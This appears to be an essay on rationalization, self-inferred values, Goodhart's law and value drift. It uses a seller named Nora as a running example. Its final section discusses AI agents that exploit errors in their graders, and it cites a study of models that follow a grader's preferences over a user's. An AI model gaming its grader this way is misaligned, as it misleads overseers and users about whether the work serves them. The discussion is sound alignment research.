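(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.14

Her confidence should fall from 50% to about 14%. That is a large revision after a single act, but it is correct given those numbers. If years of truthfulness had made her 95% sure beforehand, the same lie should have lowered her confidence only to 76%.

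Now suppose her landlord was threatening to evict her that evening unless she paid him. Under that pressure she would probably lie either way, with a probability of 0.8 if she values honesty strongly and 0.9 if she does not. The calculation becomes 0.40 / 0.85, and her confidence falls only to about 47%, because the lie was almost as likely whatever her values were.

If Nora forgets about the landlord, she will use the first pair of numbers and end up at 14% when she should be at 47%. People who overlook the pressure they were under will therefore revise their opinion of themselves too far. They can also revise it too little. If there was no landlord, but Nora tells herself that anyone in her position would have lied, she will stay at 47% when she should be at 14%. In both cases her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the situation is wrong.

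Being wrong about the act itself is worse. If Nora told the buyer about the engine but later falsely remembers lying, her confidence will fall to 14%, when telling the truth should have raised it to 69%. Allowing for pressure cannot correct this error. People in the choice blindness experiments made the same kind of error when they mistook an altered rating for their own.

Nora concluded that honesty never applied to private sales, not that she cares little about honesty. Her lie is equally likely whether she values honesty everywhere except in private sales or hardly values it at all, so it gives her no reason to prefer the more flattering account. Only other evidence, such as her past conduct, could give her one.

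### Cushman's useful fictions

In this example, Nora's values already exist and she is trying to discover them. Cushman makes the bolder claim that people often act without any beliefs or desires that explain the act, and that they can still benefit from inventing some.

He starts by asking why rationalization evolved. Suppose you want a cookie, know that the cookies are in the kitchen, and walk into the living room by mistake. If you adjusted your thoughts to fit what you had done, you would decide that you did not want a cookie, or that the cookies were in the living room. You would have turned a mistaken action into a mistaken belief or desire. If everything people did came from either good reasoning or error, rationalization would only do harm.

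Instincts, habits and social norms guide behaviour, and they tend to be useful because natural selection, experience and cultural evolution have shaped them. An infant who crawls to a drop and pulls back acts on instinct, without any belief about heights. If she then explains her behaviour by a belief that heights are dangerous, the explanation is false, because that belief did not make her pull back. But the belief is true, and she can use it to plan what to do elsewhere. Cushman calls such explanations useful fictions.

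Habits can preserve information in the same way. A person may feel uneasy about a colleague long after forgetting what he did to cause it, and by asking herself what would justify the unease she may recover something worth knowing. Cushman's example of a norm is a taboo in Fiji on certain seafood during pregnancy. A woman who follows the taboo and concludes that the seafood must be toxic can work out for herself that she should not feed it to her baby. (Dahl and Waltzer, in a commentary on the article, point out that most of the mothers interviewed in the original study already believed the food was risky, so they were not simply following a norm.)

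Cushman describes the inference with the same theorem as in Nora's case:

P(desires, beliefs | action) ∝ P(action | desires, beliefs) × P(desires, beliefs)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is how likely the act would be if the person had those desires and beliefs and acted rationally on them. The second is how plausible those desires and beliefs were beforehand, and it rules out silly explanations. For example, someone who recoils from a snake could explain her reaction by supposing that snakes fire crossbows, but she has good reason to doubt that they do. Computer scientists use a version of this calculation, called inverse reinforcement learning, to infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

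The calculation must also allow for misfires. Someone who jumps away from a rubber snake should attribute the jump to her reflexes and not conclude that rubber snakes are dangerous. This is similar to the allowance Nora makes for the landlord. Cushman leaves open how the mind allows for misfires.

One of the more persuasive examples of learning about values comes from Ullman's commentary. Researchers asked people whether they would leave Earth for ever with friendly aliens who promised to show them the universe. Most were confident of their answers, and some said they had learned from the question that they valued their relationships more than they had thought. This is consistent with people inferring their values from their own reactions, although they can be wrong about what they have learned.

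### What the critics said

In one of more than two dozen commentaries published with Cushman's article, Ellis and Schwitzgebel object that he leaves out the usual kind of rationalization, in which self-interest distorts the search for reasons, often before the person has acted. They add that this kind does social harm. In an honest argument, you can change someone's mind by showing that her reason is false or does not support her conclusion, but someone who is rationalizing just moves on to another reason.

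In his reply, Cushman accepts that there are two kinds of rationalization, which he calls self-serving and self-benefitting, and suggests that one mechanism may produce both. This is a sensible answer, but it concedes a lot, because it leaves open how much of what people ordinarily call rationalization does them any good.

Quilty-Dunn argues that rationalization protects people's good opinion of themselves, and cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. Having eaten beef is no evidence about the minds of cows, because people would enjoy beef whatever cows felt. Infants, by contrast, pull back from heights because heights are dangerous. This difference seems to me closest to the crux of the dispute.

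An act is evidence about something only if that thing helped shape the act. Nora's wish for £900 would have tempted her to lie no matter what honesty requires, so her lie is evidence about her and not about what honesty requires.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford and the psychologists Thomas and Sarnecka add that rationalization can make beliefs less accurate. In their research, people judged a child left alone to be in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were the same.

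They also argue that the process could escalate. Suppose a man walks his dog by the road rather than the river, mostly out of habit, and infers that he must be afraid of the river. The next day, because the habit persists, he avoids the river more than his new fear alone would explain. He concludes that he must be more afraid than he thought, and eventually he becomes terrified of the river. A careful reasoner would avoid this by remembering that both walks came from one habit and so are not separate evidence of fear. But if people cannot observe the causes of their behaviour, as Bem assumed, they may not be able to tell that the walks share a cause.

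Tierney and Uhlmann raise the most worrying objection for moral values. They cite research in which people with negative automatic associations about overweight people were more likely to favour higher insurance premiums for overweight employees, and justified this by the cost. These people turned a non-rational influence into an explicit policy, as Cushman's theory describes, but the influence was a prejudice. Tierney and Uhlmann doubt that these people would have welcomed its influence if they had known about it.

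Cushman replies that rationalization is useful even though people can misuse it, and that researchers have mostly looked for the misuse. He asks whether people who rationalize their charitable acts become more generous, which is a fair question but not evidence that they do. He also cites work by De Neys and colleagues, who found that people often solve a trick arithmetic problem correctly by intuition and can explain the answer only after further thought. This shows people finding good reasons after the fact, but it is much easier to check a sum than to check whether one has found the right reason for a moral choice.

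Other critics doubt that rationalization has much effect. Stafford notes that people's ratings changed little in Sharot's blind-choice experiment. Cushman answers that people had little to learn from such an artificial choice, so a rational person's ratings should barely have changed. He expects a larger effect when someone in a travel agency feels drawn to Greece and tries to work out why. This reply is consistent with his theory, but it means that small effects cannot count against it. Saxe and Nettle propose the better test of whether people who rationalize more go on to make better plans. They warn that too much of this kind of self-questioning is rumination, which accompanies depression and anxiety.

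If rationalization works as Cushman describes, it passes on whatever helped people survive and reproduce, or brought them rewards. In a commentary, Graham asks whether values acquired this way are morally right, and Cushman concedes that they may not be.

### How a belief about a value can change the value

Suppose Nora now puts the chance that she values honesty strongly at 14%. If she plans her next few sales on that estimate, she will not prepare truthful answers, and lying to buyers may become a habit. Cushman's theory allows for this, since he thinks information also passes from reasoning to habit when people repeat what they have planned. Once it has, talking Nora out of her belief about herself might not be enough to stop her lying.

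Other people can also hold Nora to the new belief. Altay and Mercier argue that people who justify themselves to others commit themselves to acting on the justification, because they lose credibility if they don't. Nora told her friend that honesty does not cover car sales, so she would look foolish if she then told the next buyer that she felt obliged to mention the engine.

Nora's estimate of her values affects what she does, so it could be wrong when she makes it and right a year later, and her conduct in the meantime would seem to confirm it. The philosopher Adina Roskies makes a related point against calling rationalizations fictions. If people act on the beliefs and desires they have made up, later explanations that mention those beliefs and desires will often be true.

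### Reward as evidence about values

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell also think that people are uncertain about their own values, but they look for evidence in reward, the brain's signals that something is good or bad, rather than in behaviour. In one of their examples, a person feels disgusted by escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Her disgust could be a sign that eating them goes against her values. But she knows that her automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth would produce the same feeling whatever her values are, so she gives the disgust less weight. Nora should make the same adjustment for the landlord.

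On this view, Nora should consider how she felt about the lie as well as the fact that she told it. She can learn little from her pleasure at the £900, since she would have enjoyed the money however she came by it. If she felt uneasy whenever she thought of the buyer, that would be some evidence that she still values honesty, unless she was only afraid that he would come back.

A critic objected that there may be no fact about a person's values for such beliefs to get right or wrong. If the brain contains reward signals and beliefs about them, but no separate record of the person's values, then which signals to dismiss as errors is a matter of choice. Someone who loves singing may find it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that the illness distorted her feelings, or that she values singing only when healthy, and no further evidence would settle which is right. The critic added that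 beliefs about one's values influence the reward signals, so a person who revises those beliefs is partly choosing what to value.

Wentworth replied by comparing values to an apple in a computer-generated video. No real apple exists, but a viewer can still learn about the one on the screen and predict how it will look next. If half the screen turns blue, she will reasonably conclude that the television is faulty. He accepted that two people with the same rewards could reach different conclusions about their values, and attributed this to their different starting assumptions.

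The first part of the objection matters less if a value is a lasting influence on a person's choices, because other people can then check her beliefs about her values against those choices. The second part is harder to answer. Once Nora's beliefs about her values affect her feelings and choices, she cannot treat either as independent evidence that the beliefs were right.

### Learning or excusing

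Yong, Li and Kanazawa, in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, distinguish two motives for rationalizing. Sometimes people do not know the truth and are trying to infer it. At other times they may know it but refuse to accept it, and look for reasons to keep the opinion they prefer. Yong and colleagues think people generally put coherence ahead of accuracy. If so, a person would find it hard to tell which motive she has, since either can leave her with an account of herself that makes sense.

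Rationalizing and learning from one's own behaviour should differ in how the person uses the evidence. Someone who is learning makes the same allowance for pressure whether or not it flatters her. If Nora blames the landlord for her lie, she should also give herself less credit for the times she told the truth because she was afraid of being caught. She should be willing to draw the same conclusion about another seller who did what she did. And she should sometimes reach unflattering conclusions, such as that she values honesty less than she had believed.

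Nora should also keep her new belief when it works against her. If she really has learned that she sees private sales as a game in which both sides hold things back, she should be fairly relaxed when a seller hides a fault from her. If she is outraged, and then returns to her lenient view the next time she sells a car, she was making an excuse.

Researchers could test for this difference by pressuring some people to lie and others to tell the truth, in ways they were likely to overlook. After everyone had rated how much they valued honesty, the researchers would reveal the pressure and ask again. If people were learning, the liars should raise their ratings and the truth-tellers should lower theirs somewhat. If only the liars changed their ratings, that would suggest they were looking for an excuse.

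## Is rationalization a case of Goodhart's law?

If Nora is making an excuse, she is treating her ability to justify the lie as a sign that it was acceptable, and then working to justify it better. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some rationalization fits Goodhart's law closely. But when a person changes what she says without misleading herself, or changes what she values, it is less clear that a proxy has failed.

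### What a case needs

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. A Goodhart effect therefore requires a goal, a proxy, optimization of the proxy, and a gap between proxy and goal caused by that optimization.

Nora's sale seems to have all of these. Her target is treating people honestly, and her proxy is a clear conscience. Her wish to think well of herself puts pressure on the proxy, which then stops being a reliable sign that she has treated people honestly.

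Pressure is the element people most easily take for granted. If Nora forgets her landlord's threat and judges herself too harshly for the lie, she has made an ordinary mistake and has not optimized anything. If Bem was right that people calmly infer their attitudes from their behaviour, then many of the changes that dissonance researchers recorded are not Goodhart effects, even where people inferred the wrong attitude.

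### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four varieties, which often occur together. In the simplest, which they call regressional, the proxy is the goal plus random noise:

proxy = goal + noise

When a proxy is inexact, picking the option that scores highest on it unavoidably selects for noise too. Suppose Nora looks back over a month of conversations and picks the one in which she feels she was most honest. That feeling partly reflects her honesty and partly her mood. If the two parts vary equally, a conversation that scores 6 points above average on the feeling will, on average, be only 3 points above average in honesty.

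It does little harm, though, because the conversation she picked is still likely to be one of her more honest ones. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that the goal keeps rising with harder selection on the proxy when the goal and the noise are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the noise. In this case, which they call benign, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero among the very highest scorers, but those scorers are still good.

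El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if very large errors in a proxy are more common than very large values of the goal, the top proxy scores come mainly from error, and selecting more strictly can give worse results on the goal. They estimate that even when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14% of options can be counterproductive. The feeling of being in the right may have errors of this kind, since people have felt entirely justified in doing terrible things, but this is a guess, and neither paper measured such feelings.

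In the extremal variety, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. For most people, most of the time, a clearer conscience probably goes with better conduct. But some people with the clearest consciences never examine what they do, and if Nora aims never to feel guilty, she may become one of them.

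The causal variety occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. A teacher who alters her pupils' grades raises them without teaching the pupils anything. Nora does much the same if she redefines honesty so that her lie no longer violates it.

*Goodhart's Imperius*, an essay based on a class its author taught around 2017 for CFAR, an organisation that runs rationality workshops, describes a less deliberate example. A man who wants to lose weight decides to weigh himself every day. High numbers upset him, so even glancing at the scale gives him a small jolt of discomfort, and after a while he stops noticing that the scale is there. He has got rid of the bad readings and kept the weight. (This could also count as extremal, since he has left the situations in which the readings tracked his weight.)

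The essay argues that brains constantly train people towards proxies like this, mostly without their noticing. It cites experiments in which monkeys' dopamine at first spiked when they got a squirt of juice, and later spiked instead when a screen announced the juice. The author calls the argument speculative. One reader objected that people function fairly well, so most of the proxies their brains learn must be good. That seems right, but their brains could still learn a few bad ones where the truth is unpleasant.

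In the adversarial variety, someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe adversaries who act before the choice is made. In their model, the chooser's proxy equals her goal plus an error, X. The adversary puts forward options for which its own goal multiplied by X is large, so these options serve it and look better than they are. When the chooser picks the highest-scoring option, she tends to pick one with a large X, and those are now the options the adversary wanted.

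### Two parts of one person

Scott Garrabrant thinks that rationalization can be adversarial even within one person. In a reply to *Goodhart's Imperius*, he described a part of himself that wants to save the world and judges actions by whether he can justify them as helping. Another part would rather goof off, so it comes up with a justification for why goofing off is the best thing he could do for the world. He compared this to someone who chooses food by its sweetness, because sweet fruit is usually nutritious, and then meets a trader who has invented candy. The trader's interests conflict with her goal of getting nutritious food but not with her sweetness test, so he can give her candy and keep the fruit.

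An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Nora volunteers at a food bank and has a free Saturday. Working would do the food bank 10 units of good, and staying in bed would do it 2, because she would be fresher on Monday. She doesn't know these figures, so she judges each option by how strong a case she can make for it. The strength of a case is the real benefit plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 5.

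One honest case for working scores 10 on average, while a single excuse for staying in bed averages 2 and reaches 10 only about one time in 18. But because part of her wants to stay in bed, she keeps thinking of excuses and weighs only the best one against the case for working.

| Excuses considered | Average score of the best excuse | Real benefit of staying in bed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
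| 10 | 9.7 | 2 |
| 100 | 14.5 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 18.2 | 2 |

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 100 excuses scores about 2 + 2.5 × 5 = 14.5. It has about a four in five chance of beating a single honest case for working. A dozen excuses are enough for the best one to match the honest case.

The noise could not do this by itself. If Nora had also thought of 100 reasons to work, the best of them would score 22.5 on average and would almost always win. Her test fails because she searched much harder on one side than on the other. It therefore doesn't matter much whether a person really contains a part with goals of its own, which is the most doubtful piece of Garrabrant's argument. On Byrnes's account, people simply look for longer when the thought of succeeding is pleasant, and that would produce the same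 lopsided search without any inner adversary. (Shard theorists have a different complaint, that a person's values do the optimizing and are not a target for something else to optimize against.)

The result depends more on how large the errors can be. With a standard deviation of 2 instead of 5, the best of 100 excuses would score only about 7, and Nora would go to work. This may be why people bend vague principles more easily than plain facts. The example also assumes that the errors in different excuses are independent, whereas real excuses tend to resemble one another. If half of the variance in the errors were common to all the excuses, the best of 100 would score 10.9 on average, still slightly more than the honest case for working.

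Nora could correct for the search if she knew about it. Someone who knows that an argument is the best of 100 can subtract 12.5 from its score and recover the true figure of 2. But Nora sees only the winning excuse, and this may be one source of Kunda's "illusion of objectivity".

Asking a friend may help. If his errors are unrelated to hers, he will on average score the winning excuse at about 2, but if he has a weakness for the same sort of argument, it will fool him too. Majka and El-Mhamdi similarly suggest that combining several proxies could make over-optimization harder, though they leave this for later research.

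The experiments on bending moral principles fit this account, but they did not record how many excuses people considered. Researchers could test the account by having participants write down the same number of reasons for each option before choosing. If the bias comes mainly from lopsided search, this should remove most of it. If participants are still biased, their wishes are probably also affecting how they judge each reason, as in Rigoli's model.

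### When only the report changes

If Nora privately admits the lie and has changed only what she says, her friend is mistaken about what she values. A psychologist who recorded her answer on a nine-point scale would be mistaken too. This is measurement error. Nora has not fooled herself, because she does not use what she tells her friend to decide how to behave.

Her report could still contribute to a Goodhart effect for somebody else. If an employer hired people according to how honest they said they were, applicants would learn what to say, and their answers would soon be of little use to the employer as a proxy for honesty. Most of the experiments on essays and choices put no such pressure on people's answers, although participants may have wanted to look consistent.

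### When she games the standard and keeps the value

Goodhart's law fits best when Nora still cares about honesty but has persuaded herself that the sale did not violate it. She might feel uneasy when the buyer's name comes up, tell the truth at her next sale, and be embarrassed to learn how long she had searched for her excuse. She wanted to be honest, but she judged herself by whether she could defend what she did, so she improved her defence instead of her conduct.

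A person can start chasing a proxy within minutes. For example, *the natural state is goodhart* describes how its writer was advising a mentor, who agreed to snap her fingers whenever a remark was helpful. The writer immediately felt drawn towards earning snaps instead of thinking about the mentor's problem. This was easy to notice because a snap is obviously different from a solution. Nora's excuse is harder to catch because it changes what she would count as dishonest, which is the standard she would use to check it.

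Nora cannot keep doing this indefinitely and still value honesty. If she uses her exemption at sale after sale and the unease fades, honesty no longer influences how she sells things, so her target has changed.

### When the value itself moves

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls one way this happens "value capture". *Value Capture* (Nguyen 2024) describes a relative who went on holiday with two friends, John and Shelley, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They skipped the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but followed the step count because it was clearer than anything competing with it.

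Nguyen defines value capture as a process that begins when a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enters a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of one of them. She adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate her decisions. Nguyen says that "the simplified version takes over" in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026).

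Nguyen's main case study shows how this differs from chasing a proxy. After a magazine began to rank American law schools, many schools gave up distinctive missions, such as serving poor local communities, because a fall in the rankings cost them donations and applicants. Their administrators may have valued the old missions as much as ever and acted against them only because of these incentives. But the rankings seem to have captured many prospective students, who stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and began to want the highest-ranked school that would take them.

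Once value capture is complete, Goodhart's law no longer describes the person's situation as she sees it. The law applies only when the proxy and the target differ, and for her the proxy has become the target. If she now cares only about her step count and takes 20,000 steps a day, she is getting what she wants.

Using a proxy does not always lead to this. In what Nguyen calls controlled use, a person can aim at step counts from day to day but still stop every few months to ask whether she feels healthier, and drop the Fitbit if she does not. He also describes a partial form, application capture, in which people describe their values as before but judge particular cases by the metric. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge an article by how often others cite it. Nora does something very similar when she says "I am an honest person" while seeing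 fewer and fewer situations as calling for honesty.

But Nora fits the definition of value capture badly in another respect, because the captured person takes her values ready-made from outside, and Nora made her exemption herself. She would be a closer match if she had adopted "buyer beware" from the forum post. Instead, she adapted a general value to her own circumstances, which Nguyen thinks people should do. He argues that values someone has adjusted in the light of experience will suit her life better than values adopted unchanged. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to climb ever harder routes, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant routes that he could climb with control, and came to love it.

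Nguyen changed his goal after finding out what it was like to climb under it, but Nora changed hers because she felt better once she had an excuse, and that feeling was no evidence of how her way of selling affected her buyers. Even so, it does not straightforwardly follow from Nguyen's argument that her new value is bad. He says that tailored values are good because they help people and communities to flourish, and Nora may flourish as a seller who does not mention faults. To explain what is wrong with her new value, one has to count the buyer's interests too.

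### If there are no true values to depart from

All of this assumes that Nora valued something definite before the sale. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, which is about how an AI system could learn what people want, the AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people may not have such definite values. Human beings are physical systems, and an observer has to choose a way of modelling a person to say what she wants. Several models may fit everything she has ever done and everything in her brain, yet imply different values. Steiner doesn't think that one of them must be the correct one.

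Nora may well be an example. One model is that she values honesty towards everyone and sometimes gives in to temptation. Another is that she values honesty towards people she knows and is polite to the rest. Both models predicted the same behaviour as long as she dealt mainly with friends and colleagues. They differ over the car sale, where her lie is a lapse under the first model but not under the second. If neither model is the true account, nobody can say that her excuse has led her away from what she really valued.

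Steiner proposes comparing different models of a person's values with one another instead of comparing a proxy with the true values. He calls this the relative version of Goodhart's law. In easy cases it leads to the same conclusions as the ordinary version, because all reasonable models agree. In hard cases, optimizing a single model is a problem because it makes that model diverge from all the others that used to agree with it.

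On Steiner's view, several things can still go wrong. Someone may interpret a person in a way she would object to, or settle conflicts between the models in a way she would dislike. Someone may also push the world into a state so strange that it no longer makes sense to say people have preferences about it. The first two problems violate what he calls meta-preferences, a person's preferences about how others should interpret her preferences and settle conflicts between them.

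Much of the charge against Nora still holds. She chose between two accounts of herself according to which one excused her, a method she would not accept from another seller. Her excuse also makes one reading of her values disagree with the rest, including her friend's view of her, her verdicts on other people's lies, and what she would have said a month earlier. That disagreement is a warning even if none of these is the truth about Nora. If staying in bed scores 14.5 on one way of judging and near 2 on all the others, she should suspect the one she has been working on.

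Steiner's objection weakens Garrabrant's own example even less. Whether a day in bed helps the food bank is largely a question of fact, so the excuse can be wrong about something definite. The objection matters most when the target is itself a value, as in the car sale.

The weak point in Steiner's version is that meta-preferences can also change. Nora might come to think that people should judge their own lapses leniently, and would then have no complaint about how she chose. Steiner admits that his standard is self-referential and considers this acceptable. It is harder to accept when someone is good at finding excuses, because she can apply the same skill to the standard meant to rule those excuses out.

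### Earlier and later standpoints

If Nora's value has moved, she would have called the change a loss a month before the sale, but a year later she may call it common sense. Neither standpoint is always the right one to judge from. The earlier Nora had nothing at stake, which seems a reason to side with her, but a rule that always favoured the earlier standpoint would count every moral improvement as a loss, including that of a man who grows up despising foreigners and gradually stops. A rule that always favoured the later standpoint would approve of any change that was thorough enough, including brainwashing.

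Some changes in values look acceptable to a person both before and after they happen. Nguyen describes a friend who taught him to enjoy jazz, and who would have been disappointed if he had still heard it exactly as she did ten years later. Someone learning to love jazz can expect her taste to change in ways she cannot predict, and can welcome that in advance. Other changes look bad from both points of view once the person remembers what she wanted. Nguyen says many people have told him they bought a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both. They could see for themselves that they had lost something.

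Given these examples, we can ask what Nora would say, both before and after the change, if she knew how it had come about. The earlier Nora might accept becoming more relaxed about private sales after ten years of buying and selling cars, if she had found that buyers expected faults and allowed for them in the price. She would think much less of the change if it came from an evening of looking for reasons with £900 at stake. If the later Nora would give up her principle on learning that it was the best of 100 excuses, then the change was a loss by her own current standard, and Goodhart's law explains how it happened.

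She might also hear the whole story and keep the principle, perhaps rightly. The two Noras would then disagree about what sellers owe buyers. Goodhart's law cannot settle that disagreement, because it describes only how a proxy diverges from a target, and they no longer share a target. They would have to argue about honesty itself, and the buyer, who paid for the engine, has as much right to a say as either of them.

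## What rationalization implies for value stability in reflective agents

Nora might never have reached her new principle if she had noticed herself looking for it. A reflective agent can think about its own thoughts and values and act on what it concludes, so it can ask whether a line of thought is likely to mislead it. Alex Turner argues that such an agent will avoid thoughts that would subvert its values, because those values influence what it thinks about. Human rationalization is a good test of his argument because people are the reflective agents we know best.

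### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) set out the argument in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, in response to a common worry in AI safety that a powerful AI will find and exploit any flaw in the values its designers give it. The worry rests on the optimizer's curse. The more options someone rates before picking the highest, the more they select for errors in their ratings, as Nora did with her hundred excuses for staying in bed.

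Turner thinks this misdescribes what values are. On his account, someone who values candy has thousands of small influences on her decisions, such as reaching for candy when she sees it or planning to get some when she is hungry. She would still value candy if she lost a few of them. These influences affect which plans she thinks of and how she evaluates them, but no part of her mind is trying to make them fire as strongly as possible, so she isn't looking to exploit a flaw in one of them.

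He illustrates the difference with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard. Suppose she finds the gym teacher attractive and overrates any plan that involves him. A son who cares about her judgement now has a reason to hang around the gym. As he gets cleverer, he will find more of her errors, and she can keep him working only if she would correctly judge every plan he could think of. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit her errors, because doing so gets no work done.

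Values also steer reflection, because deciding what to think about next is a decision. Turner imagines an AI that values diamonds. It could work on better ways to make them, or it could simulate a hostile superintelligence that would trick it into overrating some plan. It predicts that running the simulation would lead to fewer diamonds, so it doesn't. The AI can still make mistakes, just as Turner might underrate a research project because he was grumpy when he considered it, but it doesn't try to make them.

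One critic pointed out that Turner's sketch of a diamond-valuing program keeps whichever changes to a plan score higher on its diamond value, which looks a lot like pursuing high ratings. Turner replied that an agent rewarded for high ratings learns to come up with different plans from one rewarded for diamonds, because the first gets practice at studying the rater and the second at making diamonds. He admitted he had no precise definition of the difference.

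Researchers can still look for it in behaviour. If a model comes to believe that its grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may assume that the user wants that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separates these explanations by leading models to believe that the grader and the user want different things. A model that then does what the grader wants resembles the child who cares about his mother's judgement.

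### Which motive controls attention

Turner's argument would have worked if Nora's honesty had controlled her attention after the sale. She would have predicted that searching until she found a good excuse would make her less honest, and she would have stopped. But she also wanted to feel comfortable and to think well of herself, and she could satisfy both motives by convincing herself that she had been honest. Turner accepts that an agent can be wrong about whether a plan serves one of her values, and claims only that the value itself will not motivate her to deceive herself about it. Other motives still can, as in adversarial Goodhart, but within one mind.

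Nora resembles both of the mother's children. She cares partly about being honest and partly about judging herself honest. Turner's reply to his critic may also explain why she is good at making excuses. If agents learn to think of the kinds of plan that have worked before, then each excuse that eased her guilt or satisfied a friend gave her practice at finding the next one.

She also does not need to plan to fool herself, only to find one web page more pleasant to read than another. To stop herself, she would have to recognise where her reading was leading, and people reasoning towards a wanted conclusion usually don't.

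Self-awareness can help or hurt. In Batson's small experiments with mirrors, it did both, depending on whether the researchers had first raised the question of fairness. We would expect this if reflection serves whichever motive is active at the time.

A person can guard against a bad motive by acting before it takes hold. Turner describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he knows this while he is elsewhere, he will stay away from the house and try to overcome the tendency. Nora could similarly list the car's faults in the advertisement before any buyer calls. But she has to know that she will be tempted, and someone who has never caught herself making excuses has no reason to take precautions.

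One of Turner's possible replies is that human errors of this kind are small. People often misjudge plans but rarely talk themselves into disaster, and an agent that makes occasional small mistakes is very different from one that searches for the largest mistake it can find. This is a good answer to the fear that any flaw in an agent's values will be catastrophic, but a weaker one to the fear of value drift, because small errors can add up if they all favour the same motive.

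He could also reply that reflection is a matter of degree. Nora cannot inspect how an excuse came to seem convincing to her, but an AI might be able to examine its own workings and check. However, the same skills would help it build better excuses, and how it used them would depend on which motive was directing them. So this reply depends on the same assumption as the original argument.

A third reply is that people's core values mostly survive rationalization. Most adults who rationalize now and then still love their children and would not kill for money. That seems true, but these values survive partly because people rarely have much to gain by giving them up. People more often have something to gain by being dishonest, for example when selling a used car.

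Another critic noted that an agent uses its own values to decide what counts as being fooled. If Nora's idea of honesty has already narrowed to exclude private sales, her next lie in one won't violate it. She may even protect this narrower value, for instance by avoiding a friend who would argue with her. Turner's argument therefore gives an agent reason to preserve the values it has when it begins to reflect, including any that have already changed for bad reasons.

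### When an agent writes down its own values

The AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis raised a different objection in the comments on Turner's essay. Ruthenis accepts that learned tendencies steer most people most of the time, but expects highly reflective agents to outgrow this. Suppose the child who values hard work leaves school during a pandemic to live on a tropical island, where his grandmother never disciplines him and he can put off his recorded lessons indefinitely. Nothing there triggers the habits he learned in the classroom. But he can notice what those habits used to achieve, conclude that hard work is one of his values, and plan for it directly, for example by asking in advance what will distract him.

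Ruthenis thinks a mature agent will do this with all its values, combine the results into one explicit goal, and maximize it. Goodhart's law then applies after all, because the explicit goal may be a poor summary of the tendencies behind it. For example, a kind person who avoids killing, cheers people up and is a good friend might decide that she really values the greatest total well-being. She might then drop her rule against killing and do terrible things with good intentions.

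Charles Foster, who had discussed shard theory with Turner, replied that the child's explicit goal does not free him from his learned tendencies. Some tendency must have led him to adopt the goal, and some tendency must keep him working at it. Foster also asked what maximizing such a goal would mean. A tendency links situations to choices, and describing it in words does not turn it into a quantity that can be maximized.

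Foster would also bet that few children who learn to be kind and not to kill abandon those values as thoughtful adults, even if they study philosophy. He suspects that many people wear utilitarianism "as attire" and keep making decisions much as they did before. This is a reasonable guess, but he offered no data. Ruthenis replied that some people do take their philosophy seriously and that a superintelligence would too.

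Ruthenis and Foster also discussed someone who accepts a bet to sleep in a haunted house. She hates spiders but never pictures any, so her fear doesn't deter her, and she wakes up with one on her nose. Ruthenis argued that if she had known explicitly that she wanted to avoid spiders, she would have checked the plan for them. Foster agreed that she could learn to check, but said the check would change her mind only because the thought of spiders already bothered her. They eventually traced much of their disagreement to whether minds contain a planner separate from their learned tendencies.

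Foster seems right that an explicit goal gets its force from somewhere. But Ruthenis's worry applies even without a separate planner, as long as the agent's description of its values sometimes settles a choice that its tendencies would have left open. That description is part of its self-model, and it can be wrong. Nora's description will be wrong, for example, if she forgets the pressure she was under when she lied. So even if Turner is right that people don't optimize against their values, they could still optimize for a mistaken description of them.

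The AI safety researcher Nate Soares adds that reflection could change the same person's values in different ways. In *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, he observes that people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one at a time can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people or less about people nearby. Nora, who is honest with friends but less so with strangers, could likewise become more honest with strangers or less honest with friends.

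According to Soares, the motive a person feels more strongly does not always prevail. She may greatly enjoy mocking her opponents and feel only faint unease about it, yet the unease may survive reflection when the enjoyment does not. Turner replied that this is not mysterious, because a hostile impulse is likely to lose out when it conflicts with other strong, reflective values. One commenter predicted that the motives most closely tied to reflection itself, such as the desire to do science or gain power, will prevail. Self-image could easily be such a motive in people, since it is active whenever they think about what kind of person they are. If so, the more Nora reflects, the more her wish to think well of herself might shape her values.

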